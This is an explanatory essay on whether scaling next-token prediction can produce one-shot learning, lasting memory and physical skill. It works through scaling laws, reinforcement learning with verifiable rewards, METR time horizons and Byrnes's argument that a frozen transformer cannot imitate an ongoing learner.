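# Will scaling next-token prediction produce one-shot learning, lasting memory and physical skill?

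## What is being scaled and which abilities are said to be missing

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers have improved them largely by making them bigger and by training them on more text with more computing power. Some researchers expect that more computing power, data and parameters, applied to roughly the present methods, will be enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). This view is called the scaling hypothesis. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

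Sceptics expect progress from scaling next-token prediction to stall. They often point to three abilities that people have and, they say, language models lack: learning a skill from a single demonstration, remembering across tasks without outside help, and acting unaided in the physical world. Much of the dispute is about what "scaling", "learning" and "memory" mean.

### How developers make a language model

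Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs the probability that each token on the list comes next. Text suits this method unusually well because, as *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* points out, a token is a distinct unit with its own meaning, unlike a single pixel of video.

The first and broadest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns next-token prediction on a very large body of data. For a text of $T$ tokens, the quantity to minimise is the prediction loss:

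$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that actually came next, and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers inside the network that set how strongly one unit affects another. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. If the model gave it 0.01, it adds 4.6. The weights start out random, and an algorithm called gradient descent nudges them, over trillions of tokens, in whatever direction lowers the loss. The formula contains no term for facts, skills or goals. Whatever the model picks up of these in pretraining, it picks up because they help with prediction. (The curves that relate the loss to computing power and data are the "scaling laws".)

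Developers then train the model further. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that people prefer, usually using a second model that imitates their ratings. A newer one, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the ratings with an automatic check. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces RLVR to work by Lambert and colleagues in 2024 and describes the usual algorithm, which compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a piece of code and two pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25. In the simplest version, training makes the two passing attempts more likely (each is 0.75 above average) and the other six less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the weights do not change, so RLVR needs at least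 an occasional success.

RLVR also needs tasks that a program can mark, unlike planning a mission to Mars. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model's developers chose RLVR because every problem in their training set had an unambiguous check, so they could avoid using a noisy reward model.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. *Teaching AI to learn*, in the online publication Transformer, gives the example of a user telling a model that it did a good job, which has no effect on the weights. The model can take into account whatever is in its context window, the limited amount of text and other input available to it at one time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, had room for about two million tokens, or some 25 novels. Much of what people call "the AI" is the scaffold, or harness, which is the software that feeds the model input, runs its tools and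 selects what to keep for later.

### A filing rule taught on Monday

Suppose an accounting firm files its documents by an unusual scheme: client number before date, tax letters in a separate folder, and anything older than ten years in a second archive. On Monday an employee explains the scheme to an assistant built on a language model and shows it one correctly filed folder. On Friday a colleague opens a new session and asks the assistant to file forty more documents. Can the assistant file them correctly?

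*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has a compact notation for the possibilities:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

The weights are $\theta$, the state the harness keeps outside them is $s$, the new experience is $e$, and $U$ is whatever procedure turns experience into changes. If the model is frozen, $\theta_{n+1}=\theta_n$, so anything that lasts must go into $s$. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, sorts deployed systems similarly, and its levels fit the firm's case well.

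| Where the lesson sits | What changes on Monday | Friday's new session |
|---|---|---|
| Context window only | Nothing that outlasts the session | The assistant has no trace of the scheme |
| Notes or another external store | The harness state $s$ | The harness must find the note and put it in the context |
| Weights | $\theta$ | The assistant can apply the scheme with no reminder |

In the top row, the assistant may file perfectly all Monday afternoon through in-context learning, which means it adapts to the explanation and the example with no change to its weights. Keeping one session open all week does not fully solve the problem, because the harness will eventually run out of room and replace older context with a condensed version, a step called compaction. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes compaction as irreversible and often lossy, and the ten-year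 exception is the kind of detail that a summary drops.

Notes survive the session, but saving a note doesn't ensure that the model uses it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists four gates that a lesson must pass, which are preservation, access, utilisation and effect. The employee with forty misplaced documents can't tell from the result which gate failed. The harness may never have saved the rule, or it may have saved it but ranked it too low in Friday's search to retrieve it. The model may receive the note and ignore it, or follow it and still misfile the letters.

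Storing the scheme in the weights removes the need to search for it. The main drawback is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. The scheme also becomes harder to correct. If the firm changes it in March, finding the old rule among billions of numbers is much harder than editing a note. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) proposes that experience first enter the context, then accumulate in a store, and slowly pass into the weights. This would be one way to achieve continual learning, in which a system gains knowledge and skills throughout its use and keeps the old ones.

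One should first check whether memory is the problem. *Cortex* (2026) measures a "context gap", roughly the score with the relevant text present minus the score without it. If the assistant files well only when the scheme is in its context, it has a memory failure, which better notes or a weight update could fix. If it files badly either way, the problem is more likely a lack of capability, which better memory would not fix.

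### Three claims about what is enough

People who argue about whether "scaling works" are often defending or attacking different claims.

The purest version of the claim is that next-token prediction plus scale is enough to produce one-shot learning, lasting memory and physical skill. It would gain support if a model trained only by pretraining, with no reinforcement learning, acquired these abilities as it grew. It would lose support if the loss kept falling but the abilities didn't improve, or if they appeared only after a later stage of training. Commercial models can't settle this because their developers use reinforcement learning before release, so their successes aren't evidence for prediction alone.

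The best-known advocates of scaling don't defend prediction alone either. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, restated a hypothesis he first wrote down in 2017, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He listed seven things that matter: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at scale, and two matters of numerical stability. He counts prediction as one such objective and reaching a goal through reinforcement learning as another. His position is therefore a version of a broader claim, that prediction plus RLVR, tools and scale is enough. Because that claim includes tools, it allows a model to rely on a notes file for lasting memory.

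The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, raised an objection with Amodei that drew on the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton. Companies now build practice environments to teach models Excel, PowerPoint and web browsing. Patel suggested that a system with the core of human learning would not need them, so developers may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei replied that GPT-1, trained on a narrow set of literary text, generalised poorly, while GPT-2, trained on a broad scrape of the web, generalised much better. He said developers use the environments to broaden training and don't intend to cover every skill one at a time.

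Spending on environments is consistent with both Amodei's claim and Patel's objection, so it is weak evidence for either. Evidence of transfer would help decide between them. Amodei's claim would be more plausible if practice on twenty office programs made a model better at a twenty-first that no environment covered, and if gains on checkable tasks carried over to uncheckable ones such as writing a novel. Patel's objection would be more plausible if every new program needed its own environment.

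The opposing claim is that a new architecture or learning method is needed. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* shows that people who make this claim disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, wants an architecture that predicts abstract summaries of the world instead of raw words or pixels. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, wants systems that learn by trial and error without imitating human data. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes (2026) uses "real" continual learning to mean an algorithm that permanently changes the weights and builds new knowledge on top of old, as a person does over twenty years in a career.

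The best evidence for this claim would be a failure that persists as models get larger, even with full instructions in the context, but disappears when researchers change the method and keep computing power about equal. If ordinary models closed the same gap, that would count against the claim. Byrnes suggests a sharper test in which researchers remove every trace of linear algebra from a model's training data, put linear algebra textbooks in its context window, and ask it to build on them. He predicts that the model would fail, but nobody had run the experiment when he wrote.

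Saying a new method is "needed" is also a strong claim, because a new method that produced these abilities sooner would not show that the old one never could. Some work is hard to classify. Researchers at NVIDIA describe a form of test-time training, which updates some of a model's weights while it is in use, that relies on next-token prediction. Either side could claim its success, since it keeps the usual objective but no longer keeps the weights fixed. It seems fairest to count it as a new learning method that keeps the old objective, and to say so each time.

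All three claims also differ from the claim that scaling will produce these abilities. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* treats continual learning as a serious weakness of current models but notes that no particular goal obviously requires it, since a model may reach new mathematical results even if it learns a new domain less efficiently than a mathematician would. Byrnes likewise warns readers not to infer from his argument that language models can't reach superintelligence. A missing ability refutes the scaling hypothesis only if one's definition of general intelligence includes that ability.

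### Strict and lenient readings of the three abilities

One-shot skill learning means becoming able to do a new task, and variations of it, after a single demonstration. A tester picks a task absent from the training data, demonstrates it once, sets variations, and compares the results with those of the same system without the demonstration. For the accounting firm, a fair variation would be a tax letter that is also eleven years old.

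On a lenient reading, the demonstration may stay in the context window throughout. *Panini* (2026) treats in-context learning as a form of continual learning. A strict reading requires the skill to outlast the demonstration. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) supports this reading, stating that reasoning with a frozen model and transient context "is not itself continual learning". Whether the assistant that files flawlessly on Monday afternoon has learned the skill therefore depends on the reading, and further observation of that afternoon cannot settle it.

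People also disagree about what makes a task new. Byrnes imagines a person who has read two billion lines of code and argues that, without learning anything, this person could do programming jobs that take others eight hours, by recombining what they already know. By that standard, a filing scheme much like thousands on the web is a weak test of learning. But the standard can be made too strict, because people would also fail at a task that had nothing in common with their past experience.

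A model has persistent memory if information it gains in use still affects its behaviour after the session or context that supplied it has ended. Hendrycks and colleagues offer usable test items, such as a request to format a balance sheet "to match the new standard discussed this week". The tester should close the session that supplied the information, give the model unrelated work before making the request, and not hint at the answer.

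A notes file can count as lasting memory under the definition in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, which is learning during deployment that persists beyond a single session. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes are good enough for most practical purposes, with short memories always in the context and longer documentation on disk. It works through a deliberately pessimistic case in which the model has a window of a million tokens, reserves half for the current task, and does ten tasks a day that each add a thousand tokens of memories. The remaining space would last fifty days, by which time, the paper supposes, a newer model may be available to compress the notes.

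Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter. They class long contexts and retrieval as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide the lack of a real long-term store, and suggest a module that keeps adjusting the weights. This is in some tension with their test items, which are questions about behaviour, because an assistant with a well-kept notes file could answer many of them correctly. Byrnes is more consistent, since he asks for something other than recall. When a commenter described an agent that saves a user's favourite colour in a database and looks it up on request, he replied that this was definitely not what he meant by "real" continual learning, and that he did not mind what anyone else called it.

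*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes running the same system twice, once with its accumulated memory and once after a reset, to see whether the memory improves its later actions. This avoids the quarrel by measuring the benefit wherever the lesson is stored, but it doesn't settle whether the help came from outside the system. That depends partly on who wrote the note. An assistant whose own harness recorded the filing scheme on Monday has a better claim to have remembered it than one whose user pasted the scheme back in on Friday. Similar disputes arise over deployed agents and over whether test-takers may use a harness at all.

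Acting unaided in the physical world is the least precise of the three phrases. In a workable test, a robot would receive a goal in ordinary language and pursue it in a building it had not been trained in, without remote control or anyone resetting the scene. Suppose the firm's forty documents are on paper and the robot has to put them in the cabinets. A lenient tester would let a language model plan the job and a separate vision-language-action model, which takes in images and instructions and outputs robot movements, carry it out, even if engineers had rehearsed the task with the same cabinets. A strict tester would require a single trained system with no practice on the task.

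Failure at a physical task is harder to interpret than failure at one-shot learning or lasting memory, because a weak gripper can ruin a sound plan. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore leave physical abilities out of their definition, since they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Success can also mislead. Waymo's cars drive on public roads, which is evidence that machines can act in the physical world. But Transformer counts the models inside them among the AI systems that are not language models, so the cars provide little evidence about whether next-token prediction leads to physical skill.

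## What scaling curves predict

The main argument for the scaling hypothesis is an extrapolation. Larger models trained on more text with more computing power have predicted text better, and the improvement has followed simple formulas over a very wide range of scales. If the formulas keep holding and better prediction keeps bringing new abilities, the three missing abilities should arrive in time. Researchers have measured the formulas carefully, but it is much harder to check whether better prediction brings any particular ability.

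### From "The Bitter Lesson" to scaling laws

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods able to use more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on researchers' own understanding of a problem. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people think about the game. Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The essay doesn't single out next-token prediction, and Patel later used Sutton's ideas to argue against Amodei.

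In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters (weights), the amount of data and the computing power. In a power law, each tenfold increase in the input multiplies the output by the same factor. The fitted exponent for computing power was about 0.05, so ten times as much computing power multiplied the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89.

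A few months later OpenAI released GPT-3, which could pick up some tasks from a few examples in its context. The independent writer Gwern Branwen took this as a reason to trust the curves, and in "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020) he argued that lower loss should bring intelligence with it. A model trained to predict text first learns simple regularities, such as which letters are common and how words are spelled, and later learns grammar. After that, it can lower its loss further only by getting harder things right, such as who in a story knows what, or which conclusion follows from an argument. On this view, the last small improvements in prediction require reasoning.

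Kaplan's team also wrongly recommended that a tenfold increase in computing power go toward a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much training text. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the error partly to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the steps of gradient descent smaller as training goes on. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less text look less effective than it was.

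As a test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same computing power as the earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on about a fifth of the text. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the resulting rule of thumb at 20 tokens per parameter, compared with the one or two used for Gopher and GPT-3. Developers now often go far beyond 20, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

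### What ten times the computing power buys

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula, now known as the Chinchilla law:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the prediction loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E = 1.69$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term, with $A = 406.4$ and $\alpha = 0.34$, is the penalty for limited model size. The third, with $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.28$, is the penalty for limited training data.

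Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations. To spend ten times as much, one can therefore multiply both $N$ and $D$ by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. Starting from Chinchilla, the formula gives:

| Computing power | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.865 |
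| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.026 | 0.062 | 1.778 |

The first tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by 0.072, or just under 4%. This raises the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives the actual next token from 14.4% to 15.5%. The next tenfold increase lowers the loss by only 0.051. Halving the part of the loss that better training could remove takes about a hundred times the computing power.

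These figures are less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the original data and concluded that the published confidence intervals were far too narrow. In its own fit, $E$ is about 1.82, and the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.05 instead of 0.07. Hoffmann and colleagues had also noticed that their results bent slightly away from a straight line as models grew, so projections from small runs differed from those from larger runs.

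Even a drop of 0.07 may matter. For Gopher's size and data, the formula gives a loss of 1.993, only 0.057 above Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. This supports Branwen's claim that small improvements in prediction can matter a great deal. But nobody could have calculated the seven-point difference from the formula, because it contains no exam scores.

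### Which abilities come with a lower loss

The loss is an average over every token in the text, and most tokens have nothing to do with any given ability. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a calculation, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.5. The loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 0.69, but the average falls by only 0.004, about a twentieth of the fall from the first tenfold increase in the table. A model could therefore follow the predicted curve almost exactly whether or not it had learned to calculate.

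Researchers have argued over whether abilities appear gradually as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3's scores on simple arithmetic stayed close to zero until model size reached 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply.

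Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the tester gives credit only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, it passes with probability $p^5$:

- At $p = 0.5$ it passes 3% of the time.
- At $p = 0.8$ it passes 33% of the time.
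- At $p = 0.95$ it passes 77% of the time.

Steady improvement in predicting each token can look like a sudden jump in ability when a test gives credit only for fully correct answers. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, GPT-3's sudden jump mostly became a gradual improvement. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing a harsher measure.

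This explains many of the jumps, but it helps a forecaster less than it seems to. A user who wants a sum done needs every digit to be right, so the harsh measure is often the relevant one. Finding a smooth measure after an ability has appeared is also much easier than choosing it beforehand. Some jumps may survive a change of measure, too. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on several tasks models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous scoring. If that is right, a forecaster can't tell from a flat line at zero whether the method can't produce the ability or the model hasn't reached the threshold yet.

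### Running short of text

Hoffmann and colleagues used different methods to project how much text an ideally trained model of 10 trillion parameters would need, with results that included 292 trillion and 1,425 trillion tokens. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and expected developers to use it all up between 2026 and 2032.

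Developers can train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes were nearly as good as fresh text, but the benefit faded after that. Developers can also have models write new training text, or add images and video. These methods may all work, but they fall outside the conditions that produced the Chinchilla law. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the law on web pages and computer code, got similar results, and limited their claim to training that goes through the data only once.

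### Returns on the largest pretraining runs

People who think pretraining has disappointed disagree about what happened. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord writes in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that growth in computing power for pretraining "stalled out", and that since late 2024 developers have put their effort into reinforcement learning instead. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that developers had by then finished several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, including GPT-5's, without any very large jumps.

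Developers largely stopped testing the upper end of the curve if Ord is right, whereas Greenblatt's account implies that they did test it and got undramatic results. Undramatic results would not refute the Chinchilla law, which predicts smaller and smaller drops in loss, but they would be evidence against the hope that each tenfold increase brings a leap as striking as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Settling the matter would require comparing the loss of each large run with its computing power and data, because the test scores of finished commercial models are not enough.

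The evidence from 2026 is more favourable to continued progress but has the same problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal research in October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing at about twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times) and saw no strong diminishing returns. It also reports that most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing some of the research. Capabilities could therefore have advanced faster even if progress from pretraining alone had slowed. Outsiders can't separate the causes because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

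### How far reinforcement learning can take over

If RLVR now drives much of the progress, further progress depends partly on how well RLVR scales. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared two ways of improving OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. One is to train them longer with reinforcement learning. The other is to let them write more steps for each question, which takes more computing power every time somebody uses the model. He found that a gain that took 100 times as much computing power through longer reasoning took about 10,000 times as much through reinforcement learning.

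He then asked what it would take to match a whole GPT generation, meaning the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The estimate, from Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, goes as follows:

1. Each generation used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before.
2. Earlier estimates suggest that matching a 100-fold increase in training takes about a 1,000-fold increase in computing power at the point of use.
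3. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten, so three factors become six.

That is a million times as much computing power for reinforcement learning. Ord thinks developers could afford the first gains only because they started with very little computing power.

The likely reason is that a pass-or-fail reward carries little information. Ord explains in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that each token of text can teach a model up to 16 bits early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. A pass or fail supplies at most one bit for a whole attempt, however long, even if it runs to 10,000 tokens. The same number of tokens in pretraining would offer around 30,000 bits.

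Bits are not equally useful, though, and most of those 30,000 concern wording rather than whether a program works, which is what the single bit records. The million-fold figure is also a rough guess, as Ord says. It multiplies several estimates, and the central one comes from benchmark charts for a few models, all from OpenAI. If OpenAI's early training recipe was inefficient, the estimate reflects that inefficiency more than the method itself.

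There is some evidence that recipes matter. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time comparing them. They fitted the pass rate $R$ after an amount of computing power $C$ with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{k}}$$

The model's performance starts at $R_0$ and approaches a ceiling $R_{\max}$. It has made half the gain when compute reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $k$ sets how steeply it climbs. Some changes to the training recipe raised the ceiling, while others only made the climb faster. The team could forecast the result of a 100,000-hour run from its early part. The overview *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* also describes reinforcement learning as now scaling smoothly, like pretraining.

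This answers the objection that reinforcement learning scales unpredictably, but not that it is expensive, and a curve with a ceiling also gives sceptics some support. Khatri's team also measured success on held-out problems of the same kind as the practice problems, so their curves don't show the transfer that Amodei's claim depends on. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all centred on programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up similarly on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

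### METR's time horizons

The best-known curve of recent years has time on its horizontal axis instead of computing power. METR gives models software tasks that skilled people have also done, and works out how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. It calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. For each model, METR fits a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\log h - \log t)}}$$

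where $t$ is the time a person needs, $k$ is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon. When $t = h$, the probability is one half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the model can run, since models usually finish several times faster than people. A model also doesn't pass every task up to its horizon and fail every longer one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

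*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The trend had steepened over time. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, and in January METR (2026) revised this to 196 days for the whole period and roughly 131 days since 2023.

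This bears on Ord's argument. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace, then also about tenfold a year, would drop in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing power. By November it had not dropped. The prediction also covers 2027, so it may still prove correct, and the horizon can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because better pretraining, longer reasoning or a better harness may also lengthen it. Still, costs have not slowed progress on software tasks so far.

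The estimated doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the estimated horizon of any single model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Estimates are least certain for the longest horizons, because METR's older suite had few long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

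Equal steps on the curve may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A larger worry is that METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks. The November work added some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse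 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Horizons also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method, with less reliable data, to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons for computer use were tens of times shorter than those for software but grew at a similar rate. Self-driving improved more slowly.

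*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons, meaning the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, with horizons based on success rates from real work at OpenAI and Google. The OpenAI data come from *Research acceleration* (2026). The extrapolated horizon for September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's in-house horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. He inferred the benchmark horizons from a general index of model scores, so METR did not measure them directly, and some tasks in the company data may have been impossible for anyone. But these errors would have to be very large to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold.

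### Abilities nobody has plotted

METR makes its tasks self-contained so that people have no advantage over models from earlier work on a project. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who has spent a year on the project might need only twenty minutes, largely because of what they have learned and remembered. Since the tasks exclude that advantage, a model could have a horizon of 27 hours, or 270, and still begin every task knowing nothing about the last one.

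The Chinchilla law has a similar gap. Its $D$ counts the tokens a model saw in training, so it leaves out the filing scheme that the accounting firm's employee explains on Monday. A larger model may well follow the scheme better that afternoon, because in-context learning has improved with scale. But whether the model still follows it in Friday's session depends on the harness or on later changes to the weights, and the law has no term for either.

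Researchers could produce the missing curves by testing one-shot skill learning and lasting memory in a series of models trained with increasing amounts of computing power. If scores rose steadily as computing power grew by several factors of ten, that would be good evidence for the scaling hypothesis. Flat scores would count against it, though only weakly if the ability appears only above a threshold that no model has reached.

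## Theoretical arguments about whether a trained predictor can keep learning

Until someone plots those curves, much of the debate rests on arguments based on how the models work. Several of these conclude that a trained predictor can't keep learning, which may mean either that no amount of computing power would be enough or that the amount needed would be absurdly large. Scaling can't help in the first case, but it has made affordable some amounts of computing power that once seemed absurd.

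### Imitating a learner

Steven Byrnes's argument starts from the deep Q network, a 2013 program that learned Atari games by trial and error. It began with random weights, and an update rule kept changing them to better predict which moves would raise its score. Suppose someone records a deep Q network learning Breakout over a million steps and trains a transformer (the kind of network inside most language models) to predict each next move. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play ten million moves of its own. Would the transformer keep improving, as the deep Q network would, and find strategies absent from the recording?

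Byrnes thinks not, for these reasons:

1. The deep Q network improves because its weights change, over millions of steps that build on one another.
2. The frozen transformer can mimic those changes only in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from the context.
3. In practice, activations can't stand in for millions of updates to a different network.
4. So the transformer may copy the play it saw, but it won't reproduce the learning behind that play.

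The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which Byrnes deliberately limits to what is practical. He grants that an ideal imitator, one that could consider every possible program, would eventually settle on the deep Q network itself, including its update rule. But training a transformer searches a much smaller set, limited to what a transformer can compute with fixed weights. He also grants that a transformer can imitate a few steps of learning in its context, and that it could in a trivial sense compute anything by writing out each step of another computer's operation. But running one large learning algorithm already takes a lot of compute, and he expects that simulating it inside another network would take far more.

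The third premise does not depend on how the transformer was trained, and Byrnes applies the same conclusion to RLVR. If he is right, prediction plus RLVR, tools and scale is not enough either, at least for the kind of learning he has in mind.

Some researchers have tried experiments close to the Breakout case, training a student network on recordings of a teacher program as it learns. A commenter on Byrnes's post cited a graph in which the student seemed to overtake its teacher. Byrnes replied that the student had probably trained on later and better play than the graph covered, and the commenter agreed that they had misread it. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour finding a monster's weak point may likewise beat the monster in five minutes without having learned how to learn. Byrnes suggested a cleaner test, in which the recording stops while the teacher is still mediocre and the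 researchers see whether the student goes on to beat everything it saw.

### Why notes might not help

Language models can take notes, but Byrnes doesn't count notes or databases as "real" continual learning because he distinguishes information from understanding. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database of a thousand textbooks and asking him to invent a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The man could look up the safety limit for a pulsed laser, but he wouldn't know what a laser is. He would need years of study before the database was useful to him, and that study would change his brain.

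The accounting firm's filing scheme is a poor test of Byrnes's claim because the scheme combines ideas that every language model already has, such as clients, dates and tax letters. He has no reason to expect that a note about it would fail to help the model. His argument applies when the model must build on concepts that its training never covered, as in his proposed experiment with linear algebra textbooks.

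Byrnes argues that a model couldn't study the textbooks as the man could because of how a transformer's layers work. For each token, information passes up through a fixed stack of layers and never back down. To understand eigenvectors, one must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication, and each stage uses up some of the stack. When a person returns to chapter one after a month of study, their brain has changed, but a frozen model rereads it with the same weights.

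One commenter objected that writing removes this limit. Each token the model writes comes from its top layer and goes back in at the bottom, so a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to a million layer-steps in sequence. It could write an explanation of matrices suited to its own early layers and build on that later. Byrnes replied that the model's writing only adds more text to the textbook, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors to a newcomer in a single pass. The commenter agreed that current models were bad at writing such explanations, but thought that a suitable text might exist for some near-future model and that reinforcement learning could teach models to write it, though inefficiently.

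Neither side has proved its point, but the limit on layers is weaker than Byrnes suggests. A model that couldn't multiply two 20-digit numbers in one pass could still write out the partial products and add them up, because no single pass has to contain the whole calculation. Byrnes's argument also requires that understanding, unlike multiplication, can't be broken down into written steps. That may be true, since a token chosen from a list of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the activations behind it consist of thousands of numbers. But this again only makes learning slower and more computationally demanding.

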